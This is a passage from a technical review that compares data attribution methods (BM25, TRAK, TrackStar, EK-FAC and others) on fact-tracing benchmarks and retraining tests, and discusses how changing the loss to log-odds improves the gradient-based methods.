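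Park and colleagues conclude that TRAK's low score results from flaws in the benchmark, not in TRAK. The retraining test supports their criticism of the benchmark better than their defence of TRAK. It shows that a method can rank the labelled sentences poorly and still find more influential text than BM25 does. But the models answered about two thirds of the questions correctly even without the text TRAK chose, so TRAK had not found most of what their answers depended on.

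### The case for the labels

Finding supporting text is useful even if that text did not cause the answer. Chen, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *FASTTRACK*, point out that FTRACE's stated aim is to find influential examples, but its labels mark supporting ones. They resolve this by redefining fact tracing as finding training data that supports a generated statement, which helps a user check whether the statement has any basis in the data or is a hallucination.

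Under this definition, FASTTRACK is a stronger competitor to BM25 than gradient methods are. It groups the training sentences into clusters, picks the clusters whose keywords match the query, and has GPT-4 judge whether each sentence in them supports the fact. On 100 FTRACE-TREx queries and a pool of 10,000 examples, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.72, compared with 0.40 for BM25 and 0.02 for TracIn. BM25 also did much worse when Chen and colleagues paraphrased the queries. Like BM25, FASTTRACK finds supporting sentences without using the model whose answers are being traced.

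Akyürek and colleagues included BM25 "mainly as a reference point" and wrote that its lead did not make it optimal for fact tracing. They described the benchmark as a search for examples that *caused* a particular prediction, and contrasted this with ordinary document search. The retraining result counts against describing the labelled sentences as causes, but not against using them to test a search for evidence.

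### Ranking a full corpus for a larger model

Chang and colleagues measured support and influence separately. Two of them, Tolga Bolukbasi and Ian Tenney, had also worked on FTRACE. Their largest model had 8 billion parameters and was trained on C4, a collection of 365 million web passages. They turned 5,415 facts into prompts such as "Carleton College is located in the following country:" and had each method rank all 19.6 million sentences from the TREx abstracts, without first narrowing them to candidate sets. On average, only 2.5 of those sentences stated a given fact.

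Their own method, TrackStar, combines the 2022 version of TracIn with ideas from TRAK. It compares gradients by cosine:

$$\text{TrackStar}(z,q)=\cos\big(G(z),G(q)\big),\qquad G(z)=R^{-1/2}P\,\frac{\nabla L(z)}{\sqrt{V}}$$

Dividing by √*V* applies Adafactor's rescaling, and *P* is a random projection down to 65,536 numbers. *R* serves the same purpose as TRAK's matrix, but Chang and colleagues compute it partly from the queries. This gives less weight to directions that all the prompts share, such as those from their common wording. TrackStar also leaves out the embedding layer, where TracIn did best in 2022 and where TracIn's score depends directly on shared words.

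Retraining an 8-billion-parameter model for each test would have taken too much computation, so Chang and colleagues measured influence with a "tail patch". They trained the finished model for one more step on a single retrieved text and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer rose. The score is the average rise over the top ten texts for each query. In the table, Gecko is a text-embedding model made for search. Like BM25, it does not use the model under study.

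| Method | MRR, TREx | Tail patch, TREx | MRR, C4 | Tail patch, C4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.592 | +0.41% | 0.687 | +0.83% |
| Gecko | 0.620 | +0.31% | 0.636 | +0.54% |
| TRAK | 0.001 | −0.02% | – | – |
| TrackStar | 0.365 | +0.90% | 0.338 | +2.11% |
| Labelled sentences | – | +0.52% | – | – |

BM25 and Gecko were much better than TrackStar at finding sentences that state the fact, but the texts TrackStar chose raised the probability of the answer more than twice as much as BM25's did, and more than the labelled sentences did. With only the top text for each query, the increase was 1.90 percent for TrackStar and 0.89 percent for the labelled sentences, so TrackStar's lead isn't an effect of averaging over ten texts when few sentences state the fact. TrackStar also kept its lead on the tail patch when Chang and colleagues reworded the prompts in two other ways.

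The TREx sentences were not the model's training set, so those results show what a sentence *would* teach the model. For the C4 results, the methods searched passages the model had trained on. C4 has no fact labels, so another language model judged whether each passage stated the fact. In a manual check, 13 percent of that second model's positive judgments and 11 percent of its negative ones were wrong. These errors are too small to account for the gap in MRR between BM25 and TrackStar.

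TRAK's results show how much a small candidate set can inflate a method's score. When Chang and colleagues gave it about 300 wrong examples per query, as in the earlier tests, its MRR was 0.401, close to the 0.42 that Park and colleagues had reported. Over all 19.6 million sentences, it was 0.001. Much of the problem was that TRAK applies the factor 1 − *p* to a whole passage instead of to each token (word or word fragment). The gradient of the log-odds doesn't shrink for tokens the model already predicts well, so those tokens can outweigh the informative ones. When Chang and colleagues applied the factor token by token, the MRR was 0.122. Unlike the 2022 version of TracIn, TRAK also doesn't normalize the gradients.

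The negative tail-patch score means that TRAK's top choices did not help the 8-billion-parameter model. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that only the benchmark was at fault, at least for models of this size. TrackStar's results still support Park and colleagues' broader point that the text stating a fact is often not the text that most affects the answer.

The two kinds of text overlap more as models improve. TrackStar's MRR rose with model size and with more training, so its top results stated the fact more often. Chang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that better models rely more on text that contains the facts. It could also mean that the gradients of better models are easier to match to the right text. Even for the largest model, the overlap was far from complete.

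### How text without the fact can matter

Chang and colleagues also examined what TrackStar retrieved from C4. For facts whose subject and object appear together in 100 to 1,000 passages, close to 40 percent of the top ten passages stated the fact. Another 40 percent matched at least part of the subject's or object's name. Across all facts, 62 percent of the passages contained at least part of the answer. These passages may simply make the model more likely to produce that answer.

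Other passages contain indirect evidence. The top passage for the prompt that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa was about a different Alemayehu, a professor who writes on Ethiopia. A model with no information about Shumye could predict the city from his first name. The top passage for the native language of Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema gave his birthplace as Amsterdam, from which the model could infer Dutch.

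One result closely resembles the Bulgarian example. For "Disneyland is named after", the top passage explained that Gerlaw City is named after Robert Gerlaw. The passage illustrates that places often share a name with the person they honour, though it has nothing to do with Disneyland.

Some of the retrieved text looks like noise. The top passage retrieved for the city where Cadillac was formed was an advertisement for a comedy podcast. Chang and colleagues suspect that long or repetitive passages can build up a high score from many weak similarities. They did not retrain the model without particular passages, so these explanations are plausible but untested.

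### Does the tail patch favour gradient methods?

The tail patch measures the effect of one training step. TracIn estimates that effect with a product of gradients, and TrackStar uses a corrected version of that product. The test may therefore favour these two methods over BM25, which does not use gradients. This is an inference from the formulas, but some later evidence fits it.

In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) compared tail-patch scores with the results of retraining. They trained GPT2-small (124 million parameters) on 100 random halves of a dataset and checked how well each attribution method predicted the outcomes. Methods that did well on this test also tended to have high tail-patch scores. The largest exception was the only method that doesn't use gradients, which compares the model's internal representations. Li and colleagues suspect that it misses the examples that produce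 the largest updates in a tail-patch step. They did not test BM25, so the size of any bias against word search is unknown.

However, a method can use gradients and still score poorly. On C4, a version of TrackStar without the normalization and the matrix *R* scored only +0.04 percent, far below BM25's +0.83 percent. This version is the closest to TracIn's original product, so it should have scored very well if the tail patch just rewarded similarity to its own calculation.

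A more basic limitation is that the tail patch trains an already finished model on the text. A sentence from which the model learned a fact early in training may have little effect by the end. Chang and colleagues separated the facts the model already answered correctly from those it got wrong. The labelled sentences raised the answer's probability by 0.32 percent for the known facts and 1.10 percent for the others, while the text TrackStar chose raised it by 0.69 and 1.42 percent. The labelled sentences had less than half of TrackStar's effect on the known facts, but more than three quarters of it on the others. FTRACE's novel facts are closer to the second group, since the model could not answer those questions before fine-tuning.

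## Tests of 2025 and 2026 that control word overlap and retrain the model

BM25's lead on FTRACE-TREx could come from a weakness in the gradient methods or from the words that queries share with the labelled sentences. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, swapped names in the training data to break that overlap, and most gradient methods then overtook BM25. In October 2026, Yu and colleagues built a benchmark of invented facts on which BM25 was still nearly perfect. They also found a change to the loss function that greatly improves gradient methods. When they repeated the 2023 retraining test on FTRACE-TREx with a better control, deleting every labelled sentence did little harm, as in 2023.

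### Swapping the names

Jiao and colleagues first reran FTRACE on newer models. They took 6,708 of its training examples, including 5,000 that were not relevant to any query, and reworded them for models that generate text from left to right.

They then made their own test. For each of 20 pairs of entities, they took the training examples whose answer was the first entity and changed the answer to the second entity in half of them. For instance, they changed the answer to "Caciocavallo was created in the country of" from "Italy" to "Canada". After training, a model might also give "Canada" as the country where Pietro Ferrero died. The attribution method has to find the altered examples that caused this mistake.

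The table gives MRR on both tests. LESS compares gradients by cosine after rescaling them the way the Adam optimizer does. EK-FAC and DataInf are influence-function methods that approximate the Hessian with little enough compute to be used on language models, though Jiao and colleagues could not run them on the largest model.

| Method | FTRACE, Pythia-1B | FTRACE, Llama-3.2-1B | FTRACE, Llama-3.1-8B | Swapped, Pythia-1B | Swapped, Llama-3.2-1B | Swapped, Llama-3.1-8B |
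|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.680 | 0.797 | 0.850 | 0.771 | 0.683 | 0.826 |
| Embeddings | 0.231 | 0.547 | 0.500 | 0.790 | 0.758 | 0.965 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.350 | 0.265 | 0.465 | 0.836 | 0.839 | 0.970 |
| LESS | 0.273 | 0.317 | 0.010 | 0.772 | 0.807 | 0.991 |
| Gradient product | 0.111 | 0.032 | 0.010 | 0.768 | 0.786 | 0.303 |
| DataInf | 0.129 | 0.032 | – | 0.765 | 0.785 | – |
| EK-FAC | 0.197 | 0.083 | – | 0.766 | 0.881 | – |

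BM25 won easily on the FTRACE examples, but a gradient method came first for every model on the swapped examples. BM25's score varies between models because each model's query set includes only the queries it answers consistently.

Jiao and colleagues' scores don't quite support their claim that attribution "consistently outperforms" BM25 and embedding similarity on the swapped examples. BM25 scored slightly higher than three of the five gradient methods on Pythia-1B, and much higher than the plain gradient product on Llama-3.1-8B. Embedding similarity nearly tied with gradient cosine on the largest model. The evidence against BM25 is stronger on recall@50, where it came last on both smaller models.

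The swap also changes what counts as a correct result. An FTRACE proponent contains the fact in the query, but the sentence about caciocavallo, a cheese, doesn't mention Ferrero. The new test measures whether a method can find the cause of a systematic error, which is closer to influence than to support. The swap doesn't remove all word overlap either, because the altered examples still share the answer "Canada" with the model's mistake.

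Jiao and colleagues also retrained the models without the ten examples that each method ranked highest. On FTRACE, Llama-3.1-8B answered 29 percent of the questions correctly without the examples LESS chose and 39 percent without those BM25 chose. The other two models also scored lower without LESS's choices than without BM25's, even though LESS was much worse at finding the labelled sentences. On the swapped examples, 1 percent of Llama-3.1-8B's mistakes remained after deleting the examples gradient cosine chose, compared with 27 percent for BM25. The plain gradient product did worse than BM25 on both Llama models. The published results don't include a model retrained without deletions, so they can be used to rank the methods but don't show how much of each change the deletions caused.

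### Invented facts with adjustable difficulty

FTRACE and the swapped examples differ in several ways at once, so comparing them can't show which difference matters. In the Controlled Attribution Benchmark, Yu and colleagues change one property at a time. They fine-tune Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on facts it cannot have seen before.

In one task, each fact is a made-up function that returns the same value for every input. The function names and the values are new symbols added to the model's vocabulary. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the training documents in seven styles, such as tutorials and cheat sheets. The queries use the phrase "The output of … is", which never appears in those documents, and inputs that the documents never mention.

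Each fact has 1 to 50 documents. The researchers can also add one distractor per document. A distractor is a single line in the query's exact format that gives the right value for the wrong function.

The other task teaches sorting rules. One rule sends a suitcase to the "Birch" queue if it has a red strap and to "Cedar" otherwise. The query describes a "valise" with a combination of properties that no document contains.

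If a fact has *N* documents, a method's score is the share of them that it places in its top *N*. With the usual scoring, TRAK's score on the function task fell from 0.88 with one document per fact to 0.07 with fifty, and EK-FAC's fell from 0.70 to 0.45. Adding distractors reduced TRAK's score to almost zero. BM25 scored 1.00 on both tasks without distractors and averaged 0.96 with them, because the function's name or the properties in the rule identified the right documents. The benchmark therefore controls word overlap only in part, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that it needs versions where matching words does not reliably find the right documents.

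Document length partly explains why distractors hurt performance. A document's score is usually the average over its tokens, and a distractor has about 12 tokens while a real document has about 240. When Yu and colleagues summed the token scores instead of averaging them, EK-FAC's result with distractors rose from 0.06 to 0.44.

The distractors may also have real influence, because they are the only training texts in the query's format and each one trains the model to produce an answer that a query needs. The benchmark counts them as errors wherever they rank, so, like FTRACE, it assumes that only text stating the fact can be responsible for the answer.

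### Why the ordinary loss hides the answer

Yu and colleagues trace much of the gradient methods' trouble to the loss. Language models train on cross-entropy, which is −log *p* for a token with probability *p*. The alternative is the negative log-odds, −log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Their gradients are

$$\nabla(-\log p)=-\frac{\nabla p}{p},\qquad \nabla\left(-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right)=-\frac{\nabla p}{p}-\frac{\nabla p}{1-p}=-\frac{\nabla p}{p\,(1-p)}$$

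and dividing one by the other gives

$$\nabla L_{\text{cross-entropy}}=(1-p)\,\nabla L_{\text{log-odds}}$$

The two gradients point the same way, but the cross-entropy gradient equals the log-odds gradient multiplied by 1 − *p*. At *p* = 0.99, it is only 1 percent as large.

The shrinkage matters when a method combines many tokens into one document score. Suppose the token that states the fact contributes 1.0 under log-odds and the model predicts it with probability 0.99. An unrelated token contributes 0.1 and has probability 0.5. Under cross-entropy, these contributions become 0.01 and 0.05, so the unrelated token counts five times as much as the one that states the fact.

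This differs from the saturation that Akyürek and colleagues suspected in 2022, which concerned the query. If the answer is a single token, the query's factor of 1 − *p* multiplies every document's score by the same amount, so it does not change the ranking as the factors inside the training documents do.

The second change is to score a document by only its most relevant tokens. The gradient of a document is a sum over token positions, so each position can have its own score against the query. Yu and colleagues average the ten highest scores. With the log-odds loss on the function task, the answer symbol appeared among the ten highest-scoring positions 5 to 11 times as often as expected by chance. With cross-entropy, it appeared there about as often as expected by chance, or less often.

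The table shows average scores before and after both changes. TRAK has no separate token scores, so the only change to it is removing its factor of 1 − *p*.

| Method | Functions | Functions with distractors | Sorting rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| EK-FAC | 0.59 → 1.00 | 0.06 → 1.00 | 0.19 → 0.55 |
| Gradient product | 0.07 → 1.00 | 0.00 → 0.99 | 0.04 → 0.31 |
| TrackStar | 0.14 → 0.96 | 0.03 → 0.13 | 0.07 → 0.32 |
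| TRAK | 0.36 → 0.37 | 0.00 → 0.24 | 0.03 → 0.03 |

Across the six methods that allow both changes, the average gain over all tasks ranged from 35 percentage points for TrackStar to 72 for the gradient product. The best gradient methods caught up with BM25 on the functions and slightly outperformed it when there were distractors, but they remained far behind on the sorting rules. One possible reason is that the log-odds loss emphasizes the words "Birch" and "Cedar", which appear in the documents for every rule.

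The advice to drop the factor seems to contradict what Chang and colleagues found in 2024, when TRAK improved after they applied 1 − *p* to each token. The results may differ because the models assigned high probability to different kinds of tokens. In ordinary prose, a large model often assigns high probability to uninformative tokens, such as the end of a long word, and the factor rightly reduces their weight. Yu and colleagues trained their models on the same short documents up to 200 times, so the models also assigned high probability to the answers, and the factor would reduce their weight too. Neither team tested this explanation.

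### Retraining on FTRACE-TREx again

Yu and colleagues then repeated the remove-and-retrain test of 2023, also using mT5-small. They chose 50 novel facts with 11,522 proponents in total and let each method delete up to that many training examples, which is less than 1 percent of the data.

Yu and colleagues also retrained the model eight times with nothing deleted. These control models answered 86 percent of the 50 questions correctly on average, with a range of 80 to 92 percent. A model can learn a fact in one training run but not in the next, because the examples come in a different order. They measured each drop in accuracy against the control model with the same random seed.

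| What they deleted | Fall on the 50 facts (points) | Share of proponents deleted | Fall on other facts of the same relations (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every labelled proponent | 9 | 100% | 1 |
| BM25's choices | 15 | 76% | 2 |
| TRAK, as published | 8 | 13% | 4 |
| TRAK, log-odds | 40 | 24% | 12 |
| EK-FAC, as published | 30 | 17% | 11 |
| EK-FAC, both changes | 46 | 28% | 14 |
| Gradient product, as published | 7 | 8% | 3 |
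| Gradient product, both changes | 23 | 18% | 8 |

Nearly all the improvement came from the log-odds loss. EK-FAC reached 44 points with that change alone, and keeping only the top ten tokens added 2 more.

Deleting every labelled proponent made the model lose only about one in ten of the answers that the control got right. BM25's deletions seem to have done slightly more damage, but the standard error of its result is 5 points, so the two may not differ. EK-FAC with both changes did three times as much damage as BM25 while deleting far fewer proponents.

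The 2023 test had no retrained control. Park and colleagues measured each fall in accuracy from 100 percent, because they had chosen only facts that the original model answered correctly. In 2026, retraining alone lowered accuracy by 14 points, more than the falls of 10 and 12 percent they had reported for BM25 and the labelled sentences.

The loss from retraining was probably smaller in 2023, since the models still answered 90 percent of the questions after BM25's deletions. But it could account for nearly all of both falls. TRAK's fall of 34 percent is too large to explain this way, because if retraining alone lowered the score by at most 10 points, TRAK's deletions lowered it by at least 24.

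TRAK did not do nearly as well in the 2026 test in its published form. It was slightly ahead of BM25 when each method deleted 2,000 or 5,000 examples, but behind it at 11,522. The tests also differ in other ways:

- Yu and colleagues computed TRAK from one model, while Park and colleagues averaged over ten.
- They left the markers around each answer out of the loss. The model predicts these almost perfectly, so the log-odds loss would have given them full weight.
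- Every method deleted the same number of examples in 2026, whereas the totals differed in 2023.

The missing ensemble could explain TRAK's weaker result, but Yu and colleagues did not test the differences one by one. Their results confirm that the labelled sentences have little effect, but support TRAK's advantage over BM25 only after the change of loss.

### What the top-ranked texts teach

With the log-odds loss, the deletions also lowered accuracy on untargeted facts of the same relations. If the 50 facts included one person's place of birth, for example, the model also got worse at other people's places of birth. Accuracy on other novel facts of the same relations fell by 8 to 15 points, depending on the method, and accuracy on facts of other relations changed by at most 4 points.

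Yu and colleagues conclude that some top-ranked texts teach the pattern of answers for a relation, such as what kind of answer a question about birthplaces needs. The 2023 test may have had the same weakness, but it did not measure the effect on other facts.

Subtracting the fall on neighbouring facts from the fall on the targeted facts roughly corrects for general patterns. For EK-FAC with both changes, the fall was 46 points on the targeted facts and 14 on their neighbours, which leaves about 32 points. The same subtraction leaves 28 points for TRAK with log-odds, 13 for BM25 and 8 for the labelled proponents. The gradient methods still lead after the correction, so general patterns explain only part of their advantage.

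### Removing facts from pretraining

These retraining tests start from a model that saw Wikipedia in pretraining, so it may have already learned the facts there. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, avoided this problem by training models from scratch. They trained one GPT-2-type model on Wikipedia and another on Wikipedia without the sentences that mention both parts of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland. If either part was fairly rare, they also removed the sentences that mention it alone.

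Accuracy on 3,221 multiple-choice facts fell only from 20.5 to 17.3 percent. The first model had learned about 660 of these facts, and the second failed on 261 of them but gained roughly 160 others. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute such gains to the loss of competing answers. Once Warsaw no longer competes, for example, the model can choose Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic. They trained only one model of each kind, so chance may account for some of the gains and losses, and their filter may have missed sentences that use unusual names. Even so, the second model still answered correctly on about 60 percent of the facts the first had learned, and earlier exposure to the deleted sentences can't be the reason.

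Of the sentences that K-FAC, a close relative of EK-FAC, ranked in the top ten for influence, 19 percent contained both of the fact's entities and 66 percent contained only one. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers suspect that normalizing the gradients gives a single name too much weight in a very short text.

BM25 found fewer relevant sentences here than the best influence methods, but the scoring put it at a disadvantage. The test subtracted each method's score for a wrong answer from its score for the right one. For BM25, this cancels the contribution of every word outside the answers, including the subject's name. When Sindlinger and colleagues ranked by the right answer alone, BM25 improved substantially.

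### How far word search and influence agree

*Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior* (Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues, 2026) compared BM25 and EK-FAC rankings of 100,000 documents for 100 queries. On the model OLMo2-1B, the two methods shared 11 percent of their top 100 documents, compared with 0.1 percent expected by chance. When a plain gradient product replaced EK-FAC, the overlap was 1 percent. The better estimate of influence thus agreed more with word search, much as the improved methods on FTRACE-TREx found more of the labelled proponents.

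Anders and colleagues suggest using BM25 to pick candidates with little compute and then ranking those by influence. But in their results, only 28 percent of EK-FAC's top 100 were among BM25's top 1,000, so a search that kept 1,000 candidates would discard most of the text that EK-FAC ranks as most influential. They did not retrain the model to check which ranking was right.

Disagreement also occurs between other methods. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 methods on five tasks. They found low agreement between methods based on gradients, on the model's internal states and on shared words. Agreement varied with the task but was stable across models.

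One result favors BM25 even on a measure of influence. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on Wikipedia text and had it write sentences about given subjects. In a version of the tail patch, BM25's top result changed the sentence's probability by 159 percent and TrackStar's by 4 percent, the reverse of what Chang and colleagues found.

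The setting probably explains much of this. The queries were whole sentences, so a training text with nearly the same wording could change their probability a great deal, and BM25 is good at finding such text. The measure also counted both rises and falls in probability. TrackStar's top ten texts had no more effect than random ones, which suggests it hardly worked on this model.

Berdoz and colleagues' own method, DABGO, briefly trains the model towards and away from the generated sentence, then ranks training texts by how much their loss differs between the two versions. It came second to BM25 with one text and beat it with three or more. They also retrained a model on literary texts without each method's top choices, and removing DABGO's choices raised the loss more than removing BM25's. That test covered only four generated passages and examined style, for which shared words are a weaker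 clue than for facts.
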